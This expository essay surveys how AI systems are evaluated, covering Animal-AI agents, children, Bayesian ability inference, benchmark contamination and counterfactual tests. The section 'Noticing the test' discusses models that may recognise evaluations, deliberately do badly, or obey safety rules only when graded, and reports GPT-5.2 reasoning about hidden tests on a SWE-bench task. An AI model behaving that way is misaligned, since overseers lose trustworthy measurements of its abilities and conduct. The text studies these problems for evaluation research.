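In the support and gravity tests, the average entrant scored 30.6%, below the baseline's 40.7%. In a typical animal experiment of this kind, food falls through a slanting pipe and the animal has to predict where it will land. Many animals look directly below the point where it was dropped.

The organisers looked at the agents' behaviour and found that many failed to recognise food in the top half of their view, so their poor performance doesn't necessarily show that they had no grasp of gravity. Crosby and colleagues suppose that these agents had trained mainly with food on the ground and had never learned to connect food higher up with reward. The baseline responded to food colours wherever they appeared, which may be why it did better.

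An agent that doesn't recognise the food will fail whether or not it can predict the fall, so its failure is almost no evidence about whether it understands gravity. To test this explanation, a researcher could put food on a ramp in an otherwise empty arena, let the agents practise until they reliably go for it, and then repeat the gravity tests. If the scores stayed low, it would be more likely that the agents don't understand gravity.

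The finding also changes how to interpret the agents' successes. Many agents had learned something narrower than recognising food, even though they seemed to recognise it when they went straight to it on the floor. Only a test with food in an unusual place revealed the difference.

### Children on the same tests

A low score is evidence of a missing skill only if a subject with the skill would have passed. In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) therefore gave part of the battery to children aged 6 to 10. They turned 40 of the tasks into an online game, four from each of the battery's ten levels, which run from simple food retrieval to causal reasoning. Each child watched a two-minute video and could play the tutorial rounds as often as they liked. The researchers excluded any children or agents that failed too many of the four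 easiest tasks, which left 52 children and 30 competition agents to compare.

On average, the children earned 61% of the available points and the agents earned 34%. The two groups did about equally well on the first two levels, which involve fetching food and making simple choices, but the children did significantly better on the other eight. Every task was solved by at least six children, so none was impossible.

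The children had twice as long as the agents for each task and, unlike the agents, could learn from one task to the next. The agents received their speed as numbers, while the children had to judge it from the screen. Having the numbers may explain why the two best agents beat the average child at some of the tasks in which the lights went out.

In a choice between three pieces of food and six, the average child fell short of the pass mark. Children of this age can tell three from six, so something else must have got in the way, such as the controls, the time limit or how the game presented the choice. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues found no clear effect of age on overall scores and suggest that experience with video games explained more of the variation. An agent's failure on the food-choice task is therefore weak evidence that it can't compare amounts. An agent could also pass many of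 the numerosity tests without comparing amounts, by using a colour-following rule.

Some results suggest that the agents used shortcuts. They did far worse at a simple food-finding task when the walls, floor and ceiling had unusual colours, even though the colours did not affect the route. This could mean that the agents relied on the familiar colours to steer, or that the new ones disrupted their vision altogether.

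Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues also compared an earlier detour task with two versions that used a fence instead of a block. These versions differed from each other only in where the agent and the food started. Agents' scores differed significantly from those on the earlier task in one version (P = 0.031) but not in the other (P = 0.054), and they treat this as a possible sign of shortcuts. The two P values are too close together to support that. Comparing the two fence versions directly would be a better test.

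The two best agents, Trrrrr and ironbar, had overall scores within 0.2% of each other on these tasks but succeeded at different ones. Ironbar passed a task that rewarded waiting for better food, while Trrrrr failed it. The results were reversed on a similar task in which the lights went off. Anyone who had seen only one of these tasks would have concluded that one agent had self-control and the other did not. Taken together, the results suggest that neither could reliably wait.

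### First place and 61st with the same algorithm

After the competition, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2025) used the tests in a second paper, *The Animal-AI Environment*. They trained agents with PPO and with Dreamer-v3, an algorithm that learns a model of its surroundings and had done very well in Minecraft. This time the training included test items. Training began with one version of each of the 30 easiest tasks and added 30 more tasks every two million steps, until the agents were practising one version of each of the 300. After 25 million steps, the agents took all 900 tests.

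A third of those tests had been in their training environment, and the rest were close variants. Even so, the Dreamer-v3 agent would have come 25th out of 64 in the 2019 competition, and the PPO agent 61st. An agent that acted at random would have come 60th, and a new hand-coded agent 27th. In the same paper's foraging experiment, a hand-coded agent headed for food and swerved left or right when it got stuck.

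Trrrrr, the winner in 2019, had also used PPO, in a customised form, and had never seen the tests. So had ironbar, which came second. The use of PPO therefore explains very little about these scores. Trrrrr trained for 70 million steps, more than the later agents, but ironbar trained for only 20 million and still did far better than they did. Both competition agents also had purpose-designed curricula and saw slightly sharper images. Because the agents differed in so many ways at once, nobody can say how much each difference contributed, as Beyret and colleagues had warned.

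The result also shows that practice on test items doesn't guarantee a good score, so a low score doesn't prove that an agent had never seen the tests. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues expect that more training and better curricula would help.

### Language models at the controls

In *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) had three language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, control the agent on the 40 tasks the children had played. At each turn, the model received a picture of the view from the agent's position, along with the agent's current reward and remaining health. It replied with a short script that could move the agent a number of steps or turn it a number of degrees, and could include the model's reasoning in words. The prompt described the objects and dangers in the arena and included advice on distances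 and angles. Each model had three attempts at each task.

The models passed some tasks in the first two levels and only a few after that. They did not beat the ten best competition agents on any level, and the children did better than the models throughout. In a second experiment, Mecattaf and colleagues added a worked example with pictures to the prompt, to match the video the children had watched. They repeated only the first three levels, and the example made no notable difference overall.

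These failures are hard to interpret because the models had clumsier control over movement than the competition agents or the children. Competition agents and children could choose a new action at every time step, but a model received no new observations while its script was running, so it could miss food to one side if it turned the agent all the way round. Models often lined up almost correctly, went past the food and had to turn back. To limit the cost, the researchers also stopped each attempt after 30 scripts, which penalised the models most on tasks that involved many pieces of food or many small corrections.

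Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of steering may have obscured the reasoning they wanted to test. They propose training the models on simple navigation first. The practice tasks would have to leave out hidden food and tools.

The scores describe models from mid-2024 and are a poor guide to what current ones can do. The battery had been public for about four years by then, so the models' training text might have included descriptions of the tests. Prior exposure can't explain such low scores, but it might explain a high score from a newer model.

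### Checking a battery with agents of known ability

The children provided a rough check on the tests, because people know roughly what an eight-year-old can do. A stricter check requires subjects whose abilities the researchers have set themselves. In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) invented 30 such subjects and tried to infer their abilities from their test results.

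An agent that fails to find hidden food may have lost track of the food or failed to navigate to it. If it passes tests where the route is equally difficult but the food is visible, poor navigation becomes a less likely explanation. Burden and colleagues call this kind of reasoning triangulation, and they use a statistical model to apply it to many tests and several abilities at once. They first tried the model on 69 simple food-finding tests from the competition.

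1. They described each test by what it demands, for example how far away the food is, how small it is and whether it starts out behind the agent.
2. They measured each ability on the same scale as the demand. If the food is straight ahead and the agent has no preference for left or right, it has an even chance of reaching food at a distance equal to its navigation ability.
3. They wrote down how abilities and demands combine to give the probability of a pass.
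4. They ran the calculation backwards with Bayes' theorem, from the passes and failures to the abilities that would best explain them.
5. They used the estimated abilities to predict results on tests they had set aside.

The third step used these formulas:

P(reaches) = σ(N − d × (1 + b/2) + r × x)

P(sees) = σ(V − s)

P(pass) = (1 − n) × P(reaches) × P(sees) + n × c

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. N is the agent's navigation ability and V is its visual ability. The food's distance is d, and s increases as the food gets smaller. The value of b is 0 if the food starts in front of the agent, 0.5 at the side and 1 behind. The agent's preference for turning right is r, and x is −1 for food on the left, 0 in the centre and 1 on the right. The noise n is the share of the agent's behaviour that its abilities don't explain, and c is a constant based on its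 average success.

For example, suppose an invented agent has N = 5, V = 1.5, no noise and no preference for either side. If food is at distance 3 straight ahead, P(reaches) = σ(2) = 0.88. If s = 0.5, then P(sees) = σ(1) = 0.73, and the probability of a pass is 0.88 × 0.73 = 0.64. With the same food behind the agent, P(reaches) drops to σ(0.5) = 0.62, and the probability of a pass drops to 0.45. Burden and colleagues multiply the two probabilities because sharp sight can't make up for an inability to move around, or vice versa.

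For the fourth step, they started with no strong assumptions about an agent's abilities and updated on all its results:

P(abilities | results) ∝ P(abilities) × P(result 1 | abilities) × P(result 2 | abilities) × ...

No simple formula gives the answer, so a program draws thousands of combinations of abilities, drawing more plausible ones more often. The average of the draws is the estimate, and their spread shows how uncertain it is.

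The entrant Juohmaru passed 54% of the tests, mostly those with large food close by, and had a noise level of 0.26. Another entrant, daydayup, passed a similar share, 52%, but its noise level was 0.48, so the demands of the tests explained much less of its behaviour. Their estimated navigation abilities were 2.5 and 3.5 on a scale up to 5.3, but each estimate had a standard deviation of more than 1, so the difference could easily be due to chance. For agents that passed between 20% and 70% of tests, the model predicted new results better than their average success rate did.

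Nobody knew the true abilities of the competition entrants, though, so good predictions did not prove that the model had found the right causes. That was the reason for inventing agents. Burden and colleagues split into two teams. Team A specified 30 agents and simulated their results on a battery about object permanence. Team B saw only the results. Some agents were reference points, such as one that was perfect. The others were of three kinds:

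- *Achilles heel* agents have object permanence but fail tests because of some other weakness.
- *Context-specific* agents do well in some kinds of test and badly in others.
- *Fraudsters* lack object permanence but follow a rule that looks like it, such as going to the place where the food was last visible.

For this battery, Team B added abilities for memory and object permanence, and for coping with ramps, platforms and lava. When food was hidden, they used

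P(tracks the food) = P(remembers) × σ(O − k × t)

where O is the agent's object permanence, k is the number of possible hiding places and t is how long the food is out of sight. When nothing was hidden, they set this probability to 1.

With the model's help, Team B described about 75% of the agents correctly. It was very good at finding what was wrong with the Achilles heel agents, which a tester would otherwise underrate, but it failed to spot the fraudsters.

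The numerical estimates were less accurate than one might expect from the 75%. The typical (root-mean-square) error for object permanence was 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. Guessing 0.5 for every agent would give an error of 0.29 if the true values were spread evenly over the scale, and 0.5 if they were all either 0 or 1. The error was 0.13 for the 13 agents that Team A had built using only features in Team B's model.

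Agent 23, one of the others, had solid object permanence in cup tasks, where food dropped behind one of three barriers, but passed only 10% of the rest. Team B's model had no term for the type of task. It attributed the failures to poor object permanence and trouble with platforms, because only the cup tasks had no platforms. The same error could easily occur with real agents. A model with no term for the height of the food would attribute the competition agents' failures in the gravity tests to some ability it did include.

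The fraudsters are a harder problem. If food always stays where it disappeared, an agent that goes to the last place it saw food will pass as often as an agent that knows the food is still there. No statistical method can use those results to tell the two agents apart. The battery would need tests in which they go to different places, such as one where food rolls behind a long wall and must have come to rest at the far end. Even with such tests, the model needs a term for the rule of going to where food was last seen, or it may attribute the fraudster's failures to something else.

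The exercise was easier with simulated agents than it would have been with real ones. The simulated agents never moved through the arena. Team A generated their results from the profiles it had written, and both teams knew the battery and thought about abilities in similar terms. Real training can produce habits that neither team would think of. Burden and colleagues considered it extremely difficult to create varied real agents with exactly specified abilities. A more practical test would be to deliberately train a few agents to follow a known shortcut and see whether their results on the battery reveal it.

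### After the tests became public

Crosby and colleagues released all 900 tests after the competition. Researchers could then repeat the experiments, study each task and give the same tests to children and language models, but they could also train agents on the tests. Crosby and colleagues wrote that the tests were no longer hidden and that the team was adding a new secret set.

While the tests were secret, a reader could partly interpret a score without knowing how the agent had trained, because nobody had trained on the test items. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues could not report each entrant's training, because the teams treated it as proprietary. Once the tests were published, readers could no longer assume that an agent had not trained on them. An agent that could only repeat a memorised solution to one version of every task would pass 300 of the 900 tests. Its score of 33% would beat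 the colour-following baseline, and it would score higher if some of the memorised routes also worked in the other versions.

Beyret and colleagues had already asked later users to disclose how their agents were trained, and once the tests have been published, a score means little without this information. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues disclosed that their agents had practised one version of each task, so readers can ask for separate scores on the 300 practised tests and the 600 variants. A full account also has to include the rewards, because a list of the winner's training arenas would not show that it had earned a bonus for moving upwards.

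## Language models whose training overlaps the test

The tests in the Animal-AI battery could stay secret until the competition ended. Most tests of language models are *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule, and their makers usually publish them so that anyone can use them. Developers then collect training text from the web, where the questions and often the answers appear.

Overlap is hard to check because the models train on so much text. Alibaba's Qwen models learned from up to 36 trillion tokens, which would take a person more than 200,000 years to read at five tokens a second without a break. Developers can search for copies of known test questions, but paraphrases, translations and forum discussions are harder to find, and outsiders usually can't search the training data at all. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, a review of 257 papers, Dhar, Peng and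 Søgaard (2026) point out that undisclosed training data make it difficult to establish what a model has seen, and so to tell memorisation from generalisation.

Training can overlap a test in several ways. One problem in MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, is to find how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2^24 a perfect nth power. The answer is 7, because n must be a divisor of 24.

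- The training data may contain this very problem, so that the model can give the answer without counting any divisors.
- They may contain a close variant, such as the same question about 2^36 with a worked solution. The model can then copy the steps and change the numbers.
- The developers may have trained the model on thousands of other competition problems. It may have learned some number theory from them, or mostly how such problems go and what form the answer takes.
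- The model may recognise that the question comes from a test, and behave differently from how it would with an ordinary user.

### Questions that a model can finish by itself

A model that has never seen a problem has little chance of guessing how its text continues. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, used this to check whether exact test items had appeared in the training data. They gave two models of similar size the first 60% of each problem and counted how often each model reproduced the rest word for word.

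| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Llama's results suggest that the endings can rarely be guessed. Qwen's results on AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, which are newer than the model, rule out a general ability to complete maths problems. Given the same truncated questions, Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems, against 2.4% for Llama. With only the first 40% of the text, Qwen still answered 41.2% correctly.

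These numbers are hard to explain unless Qwen had trained on many of the problems. They are weaker evidence that it had memorised the answers, because a model that can reproduce a question may still work out the solution. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's responses contained coherent reasoning and sometimes valid Python code, which they take as a sign that the training text included worked solutions too. A low completion rate is also weak evidence that a model was not trained on a benchmark, because the model may have learned the answers from a page that worded the questions differently.

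Another method, which Dhar and colleagues include in their review, uses the order of a benchmark's items. If the items are in no particular order, a model that has never seen the file should assign the published order no higher a probability than a shuffled one. The chance that such a model would assign the published order a higher probability than each of 99 random shuffles is 1 in 100. A tester needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial developers don't provide.

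### Random rewards

Other researchers had noticed that Qwen's MATH-500 scores rose even when its reinforcement learning rewarded answers at random. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model can't have learned any from them. To explain the rise, Wu and colleagues considered whether Qwen had memorised the benchmark or was already so good at mathematics that almost any further training would bring the ability out.

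To separate these, they wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems of 1 to 20 steps from random numbers, so Qwen could not have seen the problems. They trained Qwen on 700 problems of a given length and tested it on another 300. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved its results. Random rewards did not reliably improve them, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

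Their explanation for the gain on MATH-500 depends on a safeguard in the training algorithm, which pulls a token's probability back when it has risen or fallen by more than 20%. A token that starts with a probability of 0.85 can't rise by 20%, because that would take it to 1.02, so the safeguard can only pull it up. A token that starts at 0.5 tends to stay between 0.4 and 0.6, where the safeguard doesn't act. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen tokens that are already very probable, which for a memorised problem are the tokens of the remembered answer.

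The results fit memorisation better than general ability, but the two sets of problems differ in more than age. MATH-500 has word problems with short answers, and the new set has long calculations with many decimal places. Wu and colleagues also had to change the reward to give partial credit for nearly correct answers. Newly written competition problems with the original right-or-wrong reward would have been a cleaner control. Part of the gain on MATH-500 also came from the model adapting to the prompt format.

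### Bug fixes that anyone could read

Programming benchmarks often take their items from public code. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code as it stood at the time. It passes if its change satisfies tests that it can't see, but the project's own fix is public.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the benchmark. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. It had 15 turns to try different prompts, and a judge model graded how much specific detail the answers contained. GPT-5 had the real fix, so it could have given the answer away, as Clever Hans's questioners did. A second judge therefore checked the cases of strong contamination to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

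All three models could reproduce the original fix, or the exact wording of the description, for some tasks. Gemini did this for one task when given only the identification number. OpenAI gives examples but not the share of tasks affected, so readers can't determine from its audit how much exposure raised any model's score.

The audit also found faults in the tests. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and judged 82 of them (59.4%) to be seriously flawed. For instance, some tests required a particular function name that the description never mentioned. A model that solved every task except these 82 would score 83.6%. The best published score was then 80.9%, so greater skill could raise it only slightly.

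These faults make some tasks good detectors of exposure. If the description omits something the tests require, a programmer with only the description and the code will almost never pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only". While working on it, the model recalled that a version of the Django software from around that time had introduced such a parameter.

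The model could have learned that from Django's release notes rather than from the benchmark. An experienced Django programmer might know it too, and it would be useful at work. But knowing it still undermines the test, which is meant to measure whether the model can work out a fix from the description.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which its contamination check had found fewer and milder cases. It later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks, so it must have passed some of the broken ones. Those passes are not reliable evidence that the model had seen those tasks in training, because some of the broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass.

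### Near copies

Removing exact copies of test questions from the training data still leaves near copies. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell uses Subbarao Kambhampati's term *approximate retrieval* for what a model does when it pieces together an answer from similar questions in its training data, without the more general ability that the benchmark is meant to measure.

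Developers who have the training data can search it for such questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a comparison of 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. The developers searched for identical passages, near-duplicates, and differently worded tasks with the same meaning. This check covered the tasks they had prepared, but it could not show what the underlying model had learned from earlier text. Researchers who can't see the training data can instead rewrite the test items so that a remembered answer is wrong.

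There is no sharp line between a close variant and an ordinary exercise. A student who has solved the problem for 2^36 and then solves it for 2^24 may have copied the steps or understood why divisors matter. To find out, a tester needs a problem on which the copied steps fail, such as one about 6^24 × 2^12. This number equals 2^36 × 3^24, so n has to divide both 36 and 24, and counting all the divisors of 24 gives the wrong answer.

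### The same practice for every model

Training can also prepare a model well for a benchmark without including anything like its individual items. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a way to do this deliberately. A program converts benchmark questions and web documents into lists of numbers, so that texts with related content get similar lists. It scores a sample of documents by their closeness to the questions, and a classifier learns to predict these scores for the rest of the collection. The developers then train the model on the highest-scoring documents. Even the top documents had a similarity of only about 0.5 to the nearest question, where 1 is the closest possible match, so a search for copied items would probably find little wrong with this training set.

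In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that training on the type of task a test uses is not malpractice, unlike training on the test data. Training on the task still distorts comparisons between models, because developers do it to different degrees. They propose giving every model the same training on the task before comparing them.

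Suppose an older model scores 45% on a benchmark and a newer one 60%, but both score 62% after practising on the same set of similar questions (the numbers are invented). The original gap probably came from unequal practice. If the newer model still led by 72% to 62% after this practice, the gap would need another explanation.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, newer models seemed to perform better than older ones for the same amount of computation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this advantage disappeared after the adjustment. The adjustment also removed most apparent cases of *emergence*, in which an ability seems to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. After the same practice, accuracy began to rise in much smaller models. Perhaps the small models had some of the relevant knowledge but couldn't handle the question format.

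This is like giving every animal the same practice with transparent barriers before a detour task. Equal practice reduces the effect of earlier experience but doesn't erase it, since an animal that has lived behind glass still has more experience. The method works best when additional practice eventually stops helping, because earlier experience then no longer gives an advantage. It also changes the test, which now measures how well a model does after practice rather than how it copes with an unfamiliar kind of task.

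Related benchmarks should rank models in the same order if they measure the same ability. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that the rankings on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MathQA, agreed much better after training. The method needs no separate training set, because the models practise on one sample question and then on the test questions themselves. That is convenient for ranking models, but it makes the test part of the training environment, so the scores can't show what a model would do with new items.

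### People practise too

Overlap between the training data and the test weakens the evidence from a high score, but it doesn't prove that the model lacks the skill. Students also practise on past exam papers, and we don't conclude from this that they have only memorised the answers.

Although Qwen's training overlapped the test, Wu and colleagues conclude that it is probably better at mathematics than Llama. In the experiment with newly generated arithmetic, training with correct rewards took Qwen2.5-Math beyond the best of 16 attempts by the same model before that training. Llama, trained the same way, did not exceed its own best of 16.

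Training a model on the type of task in a test is comparable to a student practising on past papers, but training it on the exact items is not. Past papers don't contain this year's questions, and an examiner who learned that a student had seen this year's questions would set a new exam. Practice also affects students and networks differently. Few students can memorise ten thousand worked solutions, so working through them is more likely to teach the method. A large network can store far more, so after the same practice it is harder to tell whether it has learned the method or memorised the solutions.

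A tester can sometimes allow for exposure by scoring the problems a model has probably seen separately from the rest. Suppose a model gets 80% on 500 problems, and a completion test identifies 270 that it has probably seen. If it solves 95% of those and 62% of the other 230, then 62% is the better estimate of its skill. But that estimate may be too low if the problems people copy most often are also the easier ones.

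### Noticing the test

A model may also have learned what tests look like. Benchmark questions have a recognisable style, and many training texts discuss how researchers evaluate AI systems. Some developers and outside evaluators now count how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be under evaluation.

Researchers should compare how often a model says it is being tested during tests and during ordinary conversations. A model that says so in 10% of tests and 9% of ordinary conversations (invented figures) can hardly tell the two apart. If it almost never says so in ordinary conversations, it recognises at least some of the tests. The share it recognises may be higher than 10%, because a model can respond to a cue without writing about it.

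In its reasoning on the Django task, GPT-5.2 then noted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour, and it decided to add the parameter. OpenAI presents this as a case of contamination. It may also show that the model was trying to satisfy a grader and not just follow the description. However, a model trained on many programming tasks with hidden tests might mention such tests out of habit, even if it did not recognise the benchmark.

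Recognising a test affects some conclusions more than others. A model that recognises an arithmetic test still has to find the right answer, although it may try harder than usual or deliberately do badly. A test of whether a model follows safety rules is more vulnerable, because a model could pass by obeying the rules only when it expects to be graded. Researchers can check for this by comparing the model's behaviour on test items with its behaviour on similar requests from real users, or by removing the features that give a test away and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

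### Centaur and ten million human choices

Marcel Binz, Elif Akata and colleagues deliberately made the training of their language model, Centaur, overlap its tests. They started with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further to predict what people do in psychology experiments. The training data, called Psych-101, contain over ten million choices from 160 experiments, written out as text.

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) summarise and then criticise the case that Binz and colleagues made for Centaur as a candidate for a unified model of human cognition. Centaur predicted human choices across many experiments, including some that departed from its training. The uncertainty in its predictions matched people's response times better than that of other models, and its internal states predicted brain activity better than those of the original Llama.

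One of the main examples is the two-step task. In the usual version, a participant chooses one of two rockets, each of which usually flies to its own planet but goes to the other one 30% of the time. The participant then picks one of two aliens on that planet, who may hand over treasure. Each alien's chance of having treasure changes slowly. After finding treasure on an unusual flight, people sometimes choose the same rocket again and sometimes switch to the one that more often goes to that planet.

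Binz and colleagues replaced the rockets with magic carpets, a story that was not in the training data. This partly separated the test from the training, but the structure of the task stayed the same, so habits learned from the rocket version would still work.

The measure of fit is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability a model gave to the choice a person made. Lower values mean a better fit, and guessing between two options gives ln 2, or 0.693. The last column converts each average back into a typical probability.

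| System | Average −ln p | Typical probability of the person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, given a document about the task | 0.54 | 58% |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, given the document | 0.55 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the document | 0.56 | 57% |
| DeepSeek R1, given the document | 0.58 | 56% |
| Psychologists' model of the task | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 without Centaur's training | 0.63 | 53% |
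| Llama 4 Maverick, document without outcomes | 0.669 | 51% |
| GPT-5.1, document without outcomes | 0.688 | 50% |

The five models that Da Pelo and colleagues tested with the full document were not trained on Psych-101, yet their fit came close to Centaur's. Da Pelo and colleagues therefore argue that Centaur's fit is neither unique nor good evidence of human-like thinking. They call inferring a human-like mechanism from human-like output the *ascription fallacy*.

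The experiment is weaker than it looks, because the document listed which aliens would hand over treasure in the current trial, and the models were instructed to base their choices on it. The human participants had to guess which aliens would. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed the outcomes, the two models they retested fell almost to chance level, and they acknowledge that the fit depended heavily on this information. They also advise caution in comparing the models' scores with Centaur's, because they estimated probabilities by asking each question 150 times and counting the answers, whereas Centaur's score came directly from its token probabilities.

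The results therefore don't show that an ordinary language model predicts people as well as Centaur does from the same information. They do support the more general point that a good fit can come from a mechanism quite unlike the human one, though perhaps not in the way Da Pelo and colleagues intended. A system that reads the outcomes in advance is not choosing as the participants did, yet it matched their choices better than the psychologists' model.

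The brain comparison has a similar weakness. Da Pelo and colleagues had language models write down activity levels for 14 brain regions, and these correlated with human measurements at up to 0.93. Centaur's highest reported correlation was about 0.37, on a different and harder measure. But Da Pelo and colleagues included an example of such a pattern in their models' instructions, and they accept that the models may partly have reproduced it.

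Centaur clearly outperformed the Llama model it was made from, which suggests that training on human choices taught it something about how people choose. The psychologists' model had also learned from the rocket version before the magic carpet test, although its five adjustable numbers can absorb far less than a large network can. A fairer test of the critics' claim would give every system only what the participants could see and use experiments as different as possible from those in Psych-101.

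## Tests rewritten so that a memorised answer fails

A researcher who can't find out what a model trained on can still change the test. They can alter features that don't matter to a subject with the skill but cause errors in one that relies on a remembered answer or a familiar format. Pfungst did this with Clever Hans when he kept the sums but varied whether the questioner knew the answer.

An addition test can be rewritten by changing the number base. In decimal, 15 + 26 = 41. In base 9, the answer is 42, because columns carry at nine instead of ten and 5 + 6 makes one nine with two left over. A subject that understands carrying can adapt, but one that has only memorised decimal sums will still answer 41. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) calls such variants *counterfactual tasks* because they depart from the conditions people normally assume. The models it tested, including GPT-4, scored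 above chance on most of the altered tasks. But the paper concludes that their success on the ordinary versions came at least partly from procedures that work only under the usual conditions.

Rewriting a test serves the same purpose as keeping maze types out of training, as Beyret and colleagues did. It is a weaker safeguard because testers can alter only the features they suspect, and they can't be sure the model never trained on similar alterations.

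### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, because they see that the last letter has moved forward by one. Douglas Hofstadter devised puzzles like this to study how people make analogies. A solver could instead replace the last letter with e and answer i j k e. That is not exactly wrong, but testers count only the more abstract answer as correct.

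In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave GPT-3 and university students four kinds of analogy problem, including letter strings. GPT-3 matched or outperformed the students on most types of problem. Webb, Holyoak and Lu concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model, although nobody had trained it for these tasks.

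The ordinary alphabet occurs so often in writing that a model might complete alphabetical strings out of familiarity. Damian Hodel and Jevin West therefore tried a shuffled alphabet, which begins x y l k w b f z t n and later contains the run q a h v g m u o.

In one item with this alphabet, q a h v changes to q a h m, and the solver has to change k w b f in the same way.

1. Only the last letter has changed, from v to m.
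2. In the shuffled alphabet, v is followed by g and then m, so the letter has moved on by two places.
3. The last letter of the new string is f, which is followed by z and then t. The answer is k w b t.

The ordinary alphabet is no help here. In it, m comes nine places before v, and no letter comes nine places before f.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger experiment of this kind. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and gave the puzzles to three GPT models and to 263 people, each of whom solved 14. On the simplest puzzles, people were right 75% of the time on average, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%, including results with the ordinary alphabet. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabet became stranger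 and did worst with symbols.

That contrast is clear only for the simplest puzzles. When the new string also differed in another way, such as running backwards, people's average fell to 36% and GPT-3's was 33%, though GPT-3 had not attempted the symbol versions. People also did much worse with symbols than with letters on these harder puzzles. With three such differences, everyone did badly in every alphabet, so altering the alphabet could not lower scores much further.

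### Was the difficulty only counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the altered puzzles also require a model to convert letters into positions in the new alphabet. Language models are known to be bad at counting through a list, they argued, so a model might identify the analogy and still give a wrong answer because it miscounted.

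To test this, they gave the shuffled puzzles to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. They did not instruct it to use code or tell it that positions mattered. In the example above, it wrote a short program to look up each letter's position, found that the last position had gone from 15 to 17, and applied the same step to f. Over 120 puzzles, its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people, whereas GPT-4 without code did significantly worse. GPT-4 with code had nearly identical results with a newly invented alphabet, so it is unlikely to have memorised the published puzzles.

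By Webb and colleagues' count, this version solved 70 of the 120 puzzles (58%). It made only one error in the 20 puzzles of the type in the example. In another type, the solver has to repair a sequence with one letter out of place. By the official scoring, all 20 of its answers there were wrong, but 16 of them followed a different rule that also fitted the puzzle's example. In a sorting puzzle, x k l y w changes to x y l k w. This might mean "put the letters in alphabetical order" or "swap the second letter with the fourth", but only the first reading earns a mark. People often make the same kind of error, which is a reason to look at wrong answers as well as count them.

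The comparison is flawed, though, because GPT-4 without code was told to give only the answer, while the version with code usually reasoned at length in words before answering. Its advantage may therefore have come from the code, the written reasoning or both. A third condition, in which GPT-4 reasoned in words but had no code, would have helped to separate the two effects.

Lewis and Mitchell also argue that the puzzles don't require counting. The shuffled alphabet is printed in the question, so a solver can find v and read off what comes after it without knowing that v is the sixteenth letter. When they asked GPT-4 which letter came next in an altered alphabet, it was always right, and when they asked which came before, it was right at least 97% of the time. GPT-4 could evidently find neighbouring letters, yet it often failed to use them in an analogy.

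Both sides' findings were narrower than the general claims they were defending. Lewis and Mitchell showed that these GPT models' success with the ordinary alphabet poorly predicted how they would do with a different one when they had to answer at once. Webb and colleagues showed that the failures were not evidence that GPT-4 could never work out the relation, because it usually did so on the types of puzzle where positions help when it had code and room to reason. Whether a system that needs a program for this has the same skill as a person depends on whether the skill includes keeping track of an unfamiliar order unaided.

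Two other sets of problems in Lewis and Mitchell's experiments are less open to the objection about counting. In a *digit matrix*, the solver must find the missing entry in a three-by-three grid of numbers. Webb and colleagues invented this task for their original study, so the items could not have been on the web beforehand. Their version always leaves the gap at the bottom right.

| Digit matrices | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
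|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 72% | 81% | 81% |
| Symbols instead of digits | 70% | 79% | 79% |
| Gap in a random position | 77% | 48% | 48% |

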